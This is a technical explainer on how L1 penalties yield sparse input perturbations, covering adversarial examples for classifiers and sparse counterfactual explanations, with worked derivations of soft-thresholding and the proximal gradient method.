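# L1 penalties on input changes: sparse adversarial perturbations and sparse explanations

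## Optimising an input and measuring how much it changes

An L1 penalty on input changes is a term in the objective function of a search for a small change to one input of a trained machine-learning model. The search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, until the model's output changes. The penalty grows with the sum of the absolute changes, and the search typically alters a few features and leaves the rest exactly as they were. Some researchers use these searches to find inputs that a classifier gets wrong, which helps them measure how easily an adversary could fool it. Others use them to explain a decision by naming only a few features.

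### Fixed weights, changing inputs

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, the features, and returns a score for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a neural network as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z(x) is the list of class scores, or logits. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which can be read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Z also depends on the network's weights, θ.

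Training uses many labelled examples to compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights θ, then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Input-space optimisation keeps θ fixed and changes the input x instead. The gradient then has one entry per feature, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases. A plain gradient step replaces x by x − α∇f(x), where f is the loss and α the step size. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, can compute this gradient as easily as the gradient with respect to the weights.

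Changes found by following the gradient can cause far more errors than larger random changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. Optimised changes with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused the same network no errors.

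### The common problem

Call the original input x0 and the perturbation δ, so that the changed input is x = x0 + δ. The problem is then to

minimise f(x0 + δ) + λ · size(δ), subject to 0 ≤ x0 + δ ≤ 1 in every feature.

The loss f falls as the model's output moves towards the desired output. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily changes to the input are penalised. The last condition is the box constraint, which keeps every feature in its valid range (0 to 1 for a pixel, a different range for an age or an income). A pixel that starts at 0.9 can therefore rise by only 0.1, however steep the gradient.

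Szegedy and colleagues started from a stricter version of the problem, which was to find the smallest perturbation that gives the image a chosen label and satisfies the box constraint. Since that is hard to compute in general, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss, and searched over the weight. They noted that this substitution is exact for convex (bowl-shaped) losses but only approximate for neural networks. Security researchers arrived at gradient-based searches independently. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013, used one to test how well several common classifiers withstand deliberate evasion.

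Papers differ in where they put the constant. The *EAD* attack (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) penalises both the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm, minimising c · f + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂². Here c multiplies the loss, so a larger c weakens the penalties relative to the loss. Dividing everything by c restores the form above, with an L1 coefficient of β/c.

An attacker and someone who wants an explanation can both pose this problem. The attacker wants an adversarial example, which the model must get wrong while the correct answer stays the same. For example, a 3 with a few grey specks is still a 3. A rejected loan applicant might want a counterfactual explanation, such as "with £2,000 less debt, the model would have approved you". Such an explanation is still useful if the correct answer changes along with the model's, but not if it relies on a change that no applicant could make or understand.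 Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) come close to joining the two uses in *σ-zero*, where they suggest that attacks on a minimal fraction of input values can reveal which characteristics a model's decision is most sensitive to.

### Margin, target and access

The predicted label is hard to optimise because it is constant over whole regions of the input space and has no useful gradient there. Many attacks instead use the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for horse, the margin is 1.5. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the network assigns cat a probability e^1.5 (about 4.5) times that of dog.

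An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so it has to push the margin below zero. A targeted attack names the label it wants, t. Chen and colleagues use this loss for it:

f(x, t) = max{ (highest logit among classes other than t) − (logit of t), −κ }.

If the target in the example is horse, the gap to close is 3.0 instead of 1.5. The number κ ≥ 0 sets the confidence of the result. Once the target leads by κ, the loss stops falling and any further change only increases the penalty, so with κ = 0 the search tends to settle right at the decision boundary. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning, calls untargeted attacks error-generic and targeted attacks error-specific. Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks weaker, because an attacker can always run a targeted attack against every wrong class and keep the closest result. With only two classes, as in a loan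 decision, there is only one wrong class, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

A large margin does not guarantee that the boundary is far away. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) considers the margin together with the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a logit can change as the input moves. If no logit changes by more than L per unit of input change, closing a margin m requires a perturbation of size at least m/(2L). The factor of 2 is there because the top logit can fall while its rival rises. Multiplying every logit by ten increases both the margin and L tenfold without moving the boundary.

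Computing the gradient requires full knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, which is called white-box access. Carlini and Wagner assume this access, as do Cinà and colleagues, who want a worst-case test. With black-box access, an attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The attacker can then estimate the gradient from many queries, or train a substitute model, attack it and hope the attack also works on the original. The same distinction applies to explanations. A bank can compute gradients for its own credit model, while an outside auditor may only be able to submit test applications.

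### Four measures of size

The problem still needs a definition of the perturbation's size. Four definitions are in common use, and they can rank the same perturbations differently. For example, a grey image of 100 pixels could be perturbed in two ways. A concentrated perturbation raises one pixel by 0.6 and lowers another by 0.2. A spread-out perturbation raises all 100 pixels by 0.008, about two grey levels out of 255.

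| Measure | Definition | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 count | number of features that change | 2 | 100 |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute changes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| L-infinity norm | largest absolute change | 0.6 | 0.008 |

The concentrated perturbation is fifty times smaller than the spread-out one by the L0 count, but about eight times larger by the L2 norm and seventy-five times larger by the L-infinity norm. According to *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), the L0 count encourages the most localised changes, of any magnitude; the L1 norm encourages localised changes but also limits their magnitude; the L2 norm gives small, less localised changes; and the L-infinity norm spreads the change evenly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that an L1 attack on an image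 looks like salt-and-pepper noise, with a few pixels markedly altered.

The tie in the L1 row occurs because the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes and does not count the features changed. The norm is known for sparsity because minimising it together with f produces sparse changes. A given amount of change has the most effect on the features to which the model is most sensitive, and the penalty per unit does not fall as a change shrinks towards zero.

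The L0 count is often called a norm, but it isn't one, because doubling a perturbation doubles any norm and leaves the count unchanged. The count also doesn't depend on units, whereas the other three measures would all be 255 times larger on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 than on a scale of 0 to 1. With tabular data, the choice of units can decide the answer, since a penalty on raw changes penalises a change of one pound in income as much as a change of one year in age. Rescaling the features or giving each its own weight addresses this, but someone has to choose the weights. None of the four measures can establish whether a person would notice a change, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly.

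### Price or limit

Instead of penalising change, one can limit it by minimising f subject to size(δ) ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) divides attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Fixed-budget attacks do as much damage as they can within ε, and their results are used to compute robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, which gives a distance for each input. Penalty methods are usually used for minimum-norm attacks, with repeated runs to tune the penalty weight. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* finds that attacks that use the whole budget to maximise the model's confidence in a wrong answer tend to transfer better to other models than minimum-norm attacks, but change the input more.

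When the whole problem is convex, penalising the L1 norm and limiting it lead to the same solutions, since each limit has a matching penalty weight λ. With a neural network, the penalty can miss solutions that a limit would find. Suppose that the lowest achievable loss is 3 with no change, 2.5 with a perturbation of L1 norm 1, and 0 with one of L1 norm 2. A limit of 1 gives the perturbation of norm 1, but no value of λ does, because its penalised loss is lower than that of the unchanged input only if λ is below 0.5, and lower than that of the larger perturbation only if λ is above 2.5.

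Under either formulation, a successful attack proves that an error lies within a certain distance of the input, but a failed attack is little evidence that none does. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on a network's robustness, which is useless if the attack is weak.

### What counts as a changed feature

The L0 count includes every feature that changes, even by 0.000001, so methods that only push changes towards zero can leave the count high. Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation, the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), so that they can use gradients. With their setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 adds about 0.91 to the sum, close to the full count of 1, while a change of 0.001 adds about 0.001. A thousand changes of 0.001 therefore add up to about 1, although the L0 count is 1,000. They observe that the approximation leaves many values near zero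 but not exactly zero, so they add a step that sets every change below a threshold to zero. Saving an image with 256 brightness levels also removes some tiny changes, because a change of 0.001 disappears on rounding.

The L0 count for a colour image depends on whether the unit is a pixel or one of the pixel's three numbers, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three numbers differs, and relax this rule only to compare fairly with attacks that count differently. Cinà and colleagues let each number vary independently, which gives 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 features for an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each. Thirty changed values could be spread over anywhere from ten to thirty pixels, so readers need to know which unit each paper uses before comparing L0 figures.

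### Where the penalty came from

L1 penalties are much older than adversarial examples. Geophysicists were using L1 methods by the 1970s; *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (2007) cites work by Claerbout and Muir from 1973. The best-known form in statistics is the lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). It fits a linear model while limiting the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Some coefficients become exactly zero, which makes the model easier to interpret. In his example of prostate cancer patients, the lasso kept three of eight clinical predictors. Tibshirani set a limit on the sum but noted that penalising it is equivalent, which is true for convex problems like his.

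Basis pursuit uses the same idea in signal processing. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (2001, first published in 1998), Chen, Donoho and Saunders wrote a signal as a sum of waveforms from a dictionary large enough to allow many such sums. They chose the sum whose coefficients had the smallest L1 norm. On a synthetic signal built from six waveforms, their method identified all six, while the corresponding L2 method spread the signal over every waveform that overlapped with them. For noisy signals, they used a penalty with weight λ, much as in the input problem.

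In both cases the L1 norm selects which coefficients are nonzero. When the lasso sets a coefficient to zero, its predictor drops out of the model for every patient. A zero in δ means only that one feature of one input keeps its original value; the model still uses that feature. The penalty pulls the input towards x0 rather than towards zero, so the difference from the original photograph is sparse, but the changed photograph need not be. Tibshirani's sum of squares is convex, so it has no local minima that are not global. A network's loss can have many as a function of its input, so two searches from different starting points may find different supports (sets of changed features).

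## Why an L1 penalty leaves most features exactly unchanged

### One feature

A single feature is enough to show the difference between an L1 penalty and a squared one. Let d be the change to the feature, and let a be the change that would minimise the loss if changes were free. The simplest loss of this kind is ½(d − a)². With an L1 penalty, the problem is to

minimise ½(d − a)² + λ|d|.

For positive d, the slope of this objective is d − a + λ, which is zero at d = a − λ. This value is positive only if a > λ. For negative d, the same steps give d = a + λ, which is negative only if a < −λ. When |a| ≤ λ, the objective rises in both directions from zero, so the best change is exactly zero. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, call this rule soft-thresholding and write it as d = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0).

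A squared penalty gives a different answer. The slope of ½(d − a)² + (λ/2)d² is d − a + λd, which is zero at d = a/(1 + λ). This is zero only if a is zero. For a = 0.8, the best changes are:

| λ | L1 penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.07 |

An L1 penalty leaves a feature unchanged when even a small step away from zero would raise the penalty more than it lowers the loss. The L1 penalty rises by λ per unit of change, however small the change, while the squared penalty rises at a rate of λd, which vanishes as d does. For example, if a = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, a step of 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.003. The step raises the L1 penalty by 0.005, so it isn't worth taking, but it raises the squared penalty by only 0.000025. A smaller step isn't worth taking under the L1 penalty either, because the reduction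 in loss and the increase in penalty shrink in proportion.

The same reasoning works for any smooth loss. *Why Does L_1 Regularisation Induce Sparsity?*, a tutorial on fitting model weights, shows that zero is a local minimum whenever λ exceeds the size of the loss's slope at zero. In its numerical example, the loss without a penalty is lowest at a weight of 0.295. An L1 penalty makes the solution exactly zero once λ passes 0.4058, while a squared penalty brings it closer to zero as λ grows but never reaches it.

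Whether a penalty can produce exact zeros depends only on its slope just above zero. Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, considers a family of penalties for which that slope is positive, and all of them can produce exact zeros. The elastic net can too, because its squared term adds nothing to the slope at zero.

### Subgradients and the stationarity conditions

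With many features, the usual test for a minimum is that the gradient is zero. The L1 norm has no gradient where a feature is unchanged, because |d| has a kink at d = 0. Subgradients fill the gap. A subgradient of a convex function g at a point w is a vector z for which

g(w) + zᵀ(w′ − w) ≤ g(w′) for every w′.

In one dimension, z is the slope of a line that touches the graph at w and never goes above the graph. For |d|, the only such slope is +1 when d is positive and −1 when d is negative. When d is zero, any slope from −1 to +1 satisfies this condition.

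A convex function is at its minimum exactly where zero is one of its subgradients. The loss of a neural network is usually not convex in its input, but half of the test survives: at any local minimum of the penalised problem, −∇f must equal λ times a subgradient of the L1 norm. Write gᵢ for the partial derivative of f with respect to feature i, computed at the changed input. Leaving the box constraint aside for a moment, the stationarity conditions are:

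- if feature i has changed, gᵢ = −λ · sign(δᵢ);
- if feature i has not changed, |gᵢ| ≤ λ.

Both conditions follow from changing one feature slightly. If feature i is at its original value and we move it by a tiny amount t, the loss changes by about gᵢt and the penalty rises by λ|t|. If |gᵢ| were greater than λ, a small move in the direction that lowers the loss would lower the whole objective, so the point could not be a minimum. If the feature has already been raised, raising it further adds λ per unit to the penalty and lowering it subtracts λ per unit, so one of these moves would lower the objective unless the slope of the loss is exactly −λ.

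At a solution, changing any already changed feature slightly further would reduce the loss at rate λ, and changing any other feature would reduce it at a rate of at most λ. Most features of a photograph have little effect on a given pair of logits, so a moderate λ keeps them at their original values.

The conditions don't always identify the support, because an entry can be zero even when its derivative has size exactly λ (*Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization*, 2020). This happens in the one-feature problem when a = λ. If no feature is in this position, strict complementarity holds, and the changed features are exactly those with |gᵢ| = λ.

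The box constraint loosens the conditions at the ends of the range. A pixel that has risen to 1 cannot rise further, so its derivative can be −λ or any lower value. A pixel that starts at 0 can only brighten, so it can stay at 0 however steeply the loss would fall if the pixel could get darker. This one-sided condition applies to the black background that makes up much of a handwritten-digit image.

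### How large a penalty prevents any change

Setting δ = 0 in the conditions shows when the search has no reason to leave the original input. Every feature must satisfy |gᵢ| ≤ λ at x0, which means that

λ ≥ maxᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ(x0)|.

If the largest partial derivative at a photograph has absolute value 12, leaving the photograph unchanged is a stationary point for every λ ≥ 12. One gradient computation therefore gives the upper end of the useful range for λ. With a convex loss and no ties, the feature with the largest derivative is the first to change as λ drops below that value. For the EAD objective, c · f + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², the threshold is β = c · maxᵢ |gᵢ|, and the squared term doesn't affect it.

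For a convex loss, Bach and colleagues show that zero is then a minimiser and not just a stationary point. For a network, it may be only a stationary point. In the earlier example of a penalty that misses solutions, the loss was 3 at the original input and 0 after a perturbation of L1 norm 2. Suppose the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 near the original input. With λ = 1, a search that starts at the original input stops there at once, with an objective of 3, even though the perturbation of norm 2 would give 0 + 2 = 2.

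Bach and colleagues note that every norm has a kink at zero. The L1 norm produces sparse changes because it also has a kink at every other point where at least one feature is unchanged, so each feature has its own threshold. The plain L2 norm, not squared, with the same weight λ also prevents any change if λ is at least the L2 norm of the gradient, but it is smooth everywhere except at δ = 0. Once any feature moves, the stationarity condition becomes gᵢ = −λδᵢ/‖δ‖₂, and a feature can stay at zero only if its derivative is exactly zero.

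### The corners of the L1 ball

Textbooks usually explain sparsity with a picture from Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the lasso. It applies when the L1 norm of the perturbation has a budget ε. With two features, the allowed perturbations fill a square standing on one corner, and each corner lies on an axis. Curves of constant loss spread outwards from the lowest point of the loss, and the first one to reach the square touches it at the best perturbation within the budget. If it touches at a corner, only one feature has changed. The L2 ball is a disc with no corners, so the first contact will rarely fall exactly on an axis.

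Corners are common points of contact because each one is optimal for a whole range of gradients. For a convex loss, the corner where feature 1 has risen by ε is optimal whenever g₁ is negative and |g₂| ≤ |g₁|. On the disc, the same point is optimal only if g₂ is exactly zero. *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (Chancelier, De Lara and colleagues, 2025) gives the general relation: the solution, scaled to unit norm, lies on the face of the unit ball that is furthest in the direction −∇f. For the L1 ball, points on that face change only features whose derivatives have the largest absolute value. This matches the earlier condition that every changed feature has a derivative of size λ and no other feature has a larger one.

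The two-dimensional picture can mislead, because contact can also occur along a side of the square, where both features have changed. Tibshirani wrote only that it will "sometimes" occur at a corner. With three features the ball is an octahedron, and one feature has changed at a corner, two along an edge and three on a face. Chancelier and colleagues stress that the L1 penalty doesn't control the number of changed features in advance. They study other norms, designed to give solutions with at most k non-zero entries for a chosen k.

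The picture also has smooth oval curves and no box constraint. The curves of a network's loss can bend and touch the ball in several places, and a feature's valid range may cut off the corner where a curve would otherwise touch the ball.

For linear models, a counting argument limits how many features an L1 solution can change. Schneider and Tardivel (2020) recall in *The Geometry of Uniqueness, Sparsity and Clustering in Penalized Estimation* that a lasso fit with p coefficients and only n observations has at least p − n zeros when the solution is unique. By the same reasoning, if the loss depends on an input only through K weighted sums of its features and there is no box constraint, a unique L1 solution changes at most K features. For a linear digit classifier that computes ten sums from 784 pixels, the limit is ten pixels. A deep network does not reduce its input to a few fixed sums,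 so it has no comparable guarantee.

### A linear model with three features

Suppose that a model's score is 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ plus a constant, and that the label changes once the score has fallen by 1.5, which could be the margin between cat and dog in the earlier example. Lowering feature 1 by one unit reduces the score by 3, while lowering feature 2 or feature 3 by one unit reduces it by 1 or 0.5. Each unit of L1 norm therefore reduces the score most when it is used to lower feature 1, however far that feature has already moved. The smallest L1 change that alters the label lowers feature 1 by 0.5 and leaves the other features unchanged.

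The other norms give different answers:

| Norm to minimise | Fall in features 1, 2 and 3 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L2 | 0.44, 0.15, 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| L-infinity | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Squaring penalizes large changes heavily, so the L2 solution moves each feature in proportion to its weight. Under the L-infinity norm, once feature 1 has moved by 0.33, moving the others by the same amount does not increase the norm, so the solution moves all of them.

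Dual norms give the general rule. The dual of a norm measures the most that a weight vector w can change a score when the perturbation has norm 1:

‖w‖* = max wᵀδ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

For the L1 norm, the calculation takes one line:

|Σ wᵢδᵢ| ≤ Σ |wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ (maxᵢ |wᵢ|) · Σ |δᵢ|.

The dual of the L1 norm is therefore the L-infinity norm, so changing the score by m requires an L1 norm of at least m/maxᵢ|wᵢ|, here 1.5/3 = 0.5. A change reaches this minimum only if every feature it alters has the largest absolute weight, which is why the solution is sparse. Swapping the roles of w and δ in the second step gives the smallest L-infinity norm, 1.5/(3 + 1 + 0.5), or about 0.33. Reaching that minimum requires moving every feature with a non-zero weight by the full amount. The L2 norm is its own dual, so the smallest L2 change has norm 1.5/√10.25, or about 0.47.

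The rule extends to every Lp norm with p ≥ 1. The dual is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for p > 1 the size of the best change to feature i is proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1. In the example, feature 2 has a third of the weight of feature 1, so it moves a third as far at p = 2 and a ninth as far at p = 1.5. At p = 1.1 it still moves, about 1/59,000 as far. It stays exactly unchanged only at p = 1.

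*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) applies this formula to networks by approximating the network as linear near the current input. For each rival class, the attack divides the logit gap by the dual norm of the difference between the two logits' gradients, then moves the input toward the class with the smallest result. The closest class may not have the second-highest logit. In the cat example, the gaps are 1.5 to dog and 3.0 to horse. If the largest entries of the gradient differences are 3 for dog and 8 for horse, the estimated L1 distances are 0.5 to dog and 0.375 to horse.

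With the box constraint restored and feature 1 starting at 0.3, feature 1 can fall by only 0.3. That lowers the score by 0.9, so the score must fall by another 0.6. Feature 2 is the next most effective, with a weight of 1, so it has to fall by 0.6. The L1 norm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and two features change instead of one. With the score itself as the loss, this solution satisfies the stationarity conditions at λ = 1. Feature 1 is at its limit and has a derivative above 1, feature 2 has a derivative of exactly 1, and feature 3 has a derivative of 0.5 and does not change.

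Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, base an attack on this procedure. The attack approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves the feature with the largest weight until the input reaches the surface or the feature reaches its limit. If the feature reaches its limit first, the attack moves the feature with the next largest weight. They also tested an L1 version of an older attack, DeepFool, which ignores the valid range. It fooled an image classifier (VGG-16) nearly every time while altering 0.037% of the pixels on average, but its success rate fell to 13% when they clipped the altered pixels to the range 0 to 255. A sparse perturbation relies on a few large changes, so clipping even one can undo it.

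### Ties

If features 1 and 2 both had a weight of 3, lowering either by 0.5 would be enough, and so would lowering each by 0.25. All these perturbations have an L1 norm of 0.5, so the penalty is the same whether one feature changes or both do. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that a convex problem such as the lasso has infinitely many solutions whenever it has two, because every weighted average of the two is also a solution.

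In a small basis pursuit example from Schneider and Tardivel, infinitely many coefficient vectors have the smallest L1 norm when the weights are (1, 1), but only one does when they are (1, 2). They prove that the matrices that allow such ties form a set of measure zero, so a matrix drawn at random from a continuous distribution will almost never allow one. They note that ties do occur in practice, for instance when a matrix has more columns than rows and every entry is +1 or −1.

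Near-ties also matter, especially for explanations. If two features have weights of 3.00 and 2.99, the solution is unique and changes only the first. Retraining the model could easily reverse their order, and the solution would then change only the second, even though the model's behaviour had barely changed.

### Local solutions

The stationarity conditions use derivatives at one point, so for a network they can only rule out better perturbations nearby. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes what can be computed for a classifier that is linear within each of many regions of input space. A solver can efficiently find the smallest perturbation within one region. Solving the problem in every region and keeping the best result would give the exact answer, but there are far too many regions.

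Local approximations are less reliable for sparse changes, which move a few pixels a long way, often beyond the neighbourhood where the derivatives are accurate. Modas and colleagues found that a single step to the approximate boundary often failed for this reason, so their attack computes a new flat approximation of the boundary after each step until the label changes. The features it ends up changing can include some whose derivatives were small at the original input, and can leave out the one whose derivative was largest there.

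### Shrinkage

The penalty also shrinks the changes that remain. In the one-feature problem, soft-thresholding reduces every nonzero change by λ, so a desired change of 0.8 becomes 0.3 when λ = 0.5. Statisticians call this shrinkage bias. In the general problem, each changed feature stops at a point where changing it further would still reduce the loss at rate λ.

This can make an attack fail. In the three-weight model without the cap, suppose the loss is ½s², where s is the distance of the score above the decision boundary (initially 1.5). The partial derivatives at the original input are 4.5, 1.5 and 0.75. With λ = 0.9, the solution lowers feature 1 by 0.4 and leaves the other two unchanged. The score is then still 0.3 above the boundary, so the label stays the same. Feature 1 falls by 0.5 − λ/9 until λ reaches 4.5, so no positive λ brings the score to the boundary. By contrast, a margin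 loss that equals s until the boundary and zero beyond it has a constant slope of 3 with respect to feature 1 until the boundary, so any λ below 3 gives the full change of 0.5 and any λ above 3 gives none.

In regression, shrinkage can also cause the lasso to select the wrong predictors. Zhang simulated 300 observations of 200 predictors, only some of which had an effect, and counted how often each method selected exactly the right ones. At one standard penalty level, the lasso succeeded in 45% of runs when 10 predictors mattered and in none when 40 did. Zhang's alternative penalty succeeded in 77% and 81% of runs, respectively. Its slope starts at λ, which allows exact zeros, then declines to zero, so sufficiently large coefficients are not shrunk. These success rates don't carry over to input changes, where there is no true perturbation to recover.

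Zhang's penalty is not convex, which is a real drawback in regression, where the lasso problem is convex. This matters less when f is a neural network, because the problem already has local minima. Cerone, Fosson and colleagues (2025), in *Integral control of the proximal gradient method for unbiased sparse optimization*, keep the L1 penalty but adjust its weights as the algorithm runs, aiming to bring the gradient of f to zero. Their convergence analysis covers strongly convex losses, which excludes most networks. A simpler remedy is to keep the features that the L1 penalty selected and minimise the loss again over them alone, without the penalty. In the example with the loss ½s², this lowers feature 1 by the full 0.5 and brings the score exactly to the boundary.

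## Soft-thresholding and the proximal gradient method

The kink in the L1 norm at zero keeps features unchanged at the solution, but it also makes the solution hard to reach by ordinary gradient descent. The proximal gradient method instead takes a gradient step on the loss f alone, then applies soft-thresholding, which accounts for the penalty exactly. Each iteration requires one gradient and a little arithmetic per feature, so on a neural network it takes about as much computation as a step of plain gradient descent.

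### The proximal operator

For a convex function h and a number γ > 0, Udell (2025), in *Lecture 14*, defines the proximal operator as

prox_γh(v) = the x that minimises h(x) + (1/2γ)‖x − v‖₂².

The result balances a low value of h against a short distance from v, and a larger γ allows a longer move. If h is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the operator returns the point in the set nearest to v. If the set is a box, the operator clips each feature to its range. Parikh and Boyd (2014) write in *Proximal Algorithms* that methods built on this operator play the same role for large, constrained or non-smooth problems that Newton's method plays for smooth problems of modest size.

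When h is the L1 norm, both terms are sums over features, so we can minimise |x| + (1/2γ)(x − v)² separately for each feature. Multiplying by γ turns this into the one-feature problem from the previous section, with v in place of a and γ in place of λ. The proximal operator of the L1 norm is therefore soft-thresholding applied to each feature, S_γ(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − γ, 0). With γ = 0.5, it turns −0.7 into −0.2 and 0.4 into 0. Udell also proves that a proximal operator never moves two points further apart, so thresholding cannot amplify an error made in the gradient step.

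### Deriving the update

Suppose that the gradient of f changes at a limited rate: between any two perturbations, it changes by at most L times the distance between them. (This L bounds the gradient, unlike the earlier constant, which bounded the logits.) The loss then lies below a quadratic bowl that touches it at the current perturbation δ. For any new perturbation δ′ and any step size η ≤ 1/L,

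f(δ′) ≤ f(δ) + ∇f(δ)ᵀ(δ′ − δ) + (1/2η)‖δ′ − δ‖₂².

Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, obtain the update by adding the penalty to the right-hand side and minimising the sum. Completing the square turns the terms that depend on δ′ into

(1/2η)‖δ′ − (δ − η∇f(δ))‖₂² + λ‖δ′‖₁.

Multiplying by η gives the problem that soft-thresholding solves, with threshold ηλ. The update is therefore

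δ ← S_ηλ(δ − η∇f(δ)).

This method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Because the bowl lies above the loss and touches it at δ, lowering the bowl plus the penalty also lowers the true objective or leaves it unchanged. Beck and Teboulle note that many researchers developed the algorithm independently for signal processing, and trace it to forward-backward schemes from the 1970s.

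The threshold is the step size times the penalty weight, not the penalty weight alone. Once the update stops changing δ, a feature with δᵢ > 0 satisfies δᵢ = δᵢ − ηgᵢ − ηλ, where gᵢ is its partial derivative, so gᵢ = −λ. A feature with δᵢ = 0 satisfies |ηgᵢ| ≤ ηλ, so |gᵢ| ≤ λ. The step size cancels, leaving the stationarity conditions from the previous section. With a different threshold τ, the algorithm solves the problem with penalty weight τ/η. For example, if λ = 1 and η = 0.01, a threshold of 1 makes the penalty weight a hundred times too large. Halving the step size during the search without changing the threshold doubles the effective penalty weight.

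When a budget on the L1 norm replaces the penalty, the update still includes soft-thresholding, but the threshold is no longer ηλ. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that the threshold then varies between iterations according to the budget.

### An example with two features

Take the loss f(δ) = ½δᵀHδ − bᵀδ, with

H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and b = (3, 1.2).

Its gradient is Hδ − b, so the loss initially falls at a rate of 3 as feature 1 rises and at a rate of 1.2 as feature 2 rises. Because of the off-diagonal entries of H, raising one feature reduces the benefit of raising the other. The largest eigenvalue of H is 3, so L = 3 and the step size can be η = 1/3. With λ = 1, the threshold is 1/3.

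| Step | After the gradient step | After thresholding | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1.000, 0.400) | (0.667, 0.067) | −0.853 |
| 2 | (1.200, 0.200) | (0.867, 0) | −0.982 |
| 3 | (1.289, 0.111) | (0.956, 0) | −0.998 |
| Limit | (1.333, 0.067) | (1, 0) | −1 |

Feature 2 enters at the first step because its derivative at the original input, −1.2, is larger in magnitude than λ. By the second step, the change in feature 1 has made changing feature 2 less useful, and thresholding sets the change in feature 2 back to exactly zero. At the solution, the derivatives are −1 and −0.2, as the stationarity conditions require. A large derivative at the original input therefore does not guarantee that a feature is in the final support.

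Replacing the L1 penalty with ½‖δ‖₂² gives the linear system (H + I)δ = b, whose solution, (0.975, 0.075), changes both features. With no penalty, the best perturbation is (1.6, −0.2), which moves feature 2 in the opposite direction from ISTA's first step.

In the same example, the values after the first gradient step are 1 and 0.4. Using the wrong threshold of 1 sets both to zero, so the search never leaves the original input. Dividing this threshold by the step size gives an effective penalty weight of 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3, which is the smallest weight that prevents any change.

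### Why ordinary gradient steps hover near zero

A simpler approach, the subgradient method, differentiates the whole objective, including the penalty, and follows the result downhill. The method needs a slope for |δᵢ| at δᵢ = 0, where the derivative is undefined, and automatic differentiation software such as PyTorch uses 0.

In the two-feature example, again with η = 1/3, this method moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0.4), then to (0.867, −0.133), and then alternates between those last two points forever. Feature 2 keeps jumping across zero. Near the solution, the objective's slope for this feature is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 when the feature is slightly positive and −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 when it is slightly negative, so each step pushes it toward zero. Neither slope shrinks as the feature approaches zero, so the jumps don't shrink either. A step size of 0.01 reduces them to about 0.01. If the feature did land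 exactly on zero, the software would set the penalty's slope to 0, leaving a total slope of −0.2, and the next step would move the feature off zero again.

*Proximal algorithms* (Davenport, 2021) notes that the subgradient method may not converge with a fixed step size. Steps that shrink over time can bring the feature ever closer to zero, but it would reach exactly zero only by coincidence.

Adam, an optimiser for training networks, has the same problem. It divides a running average of each feature's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step these have the same magnitude, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by about the full learning rate, including pixels that barely affect the output. Later steps push many of these pixels back towards zero but repeatedly overshoot it. The reported number of changed features then depends on the cutoff chosen for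 counting a change as zero.

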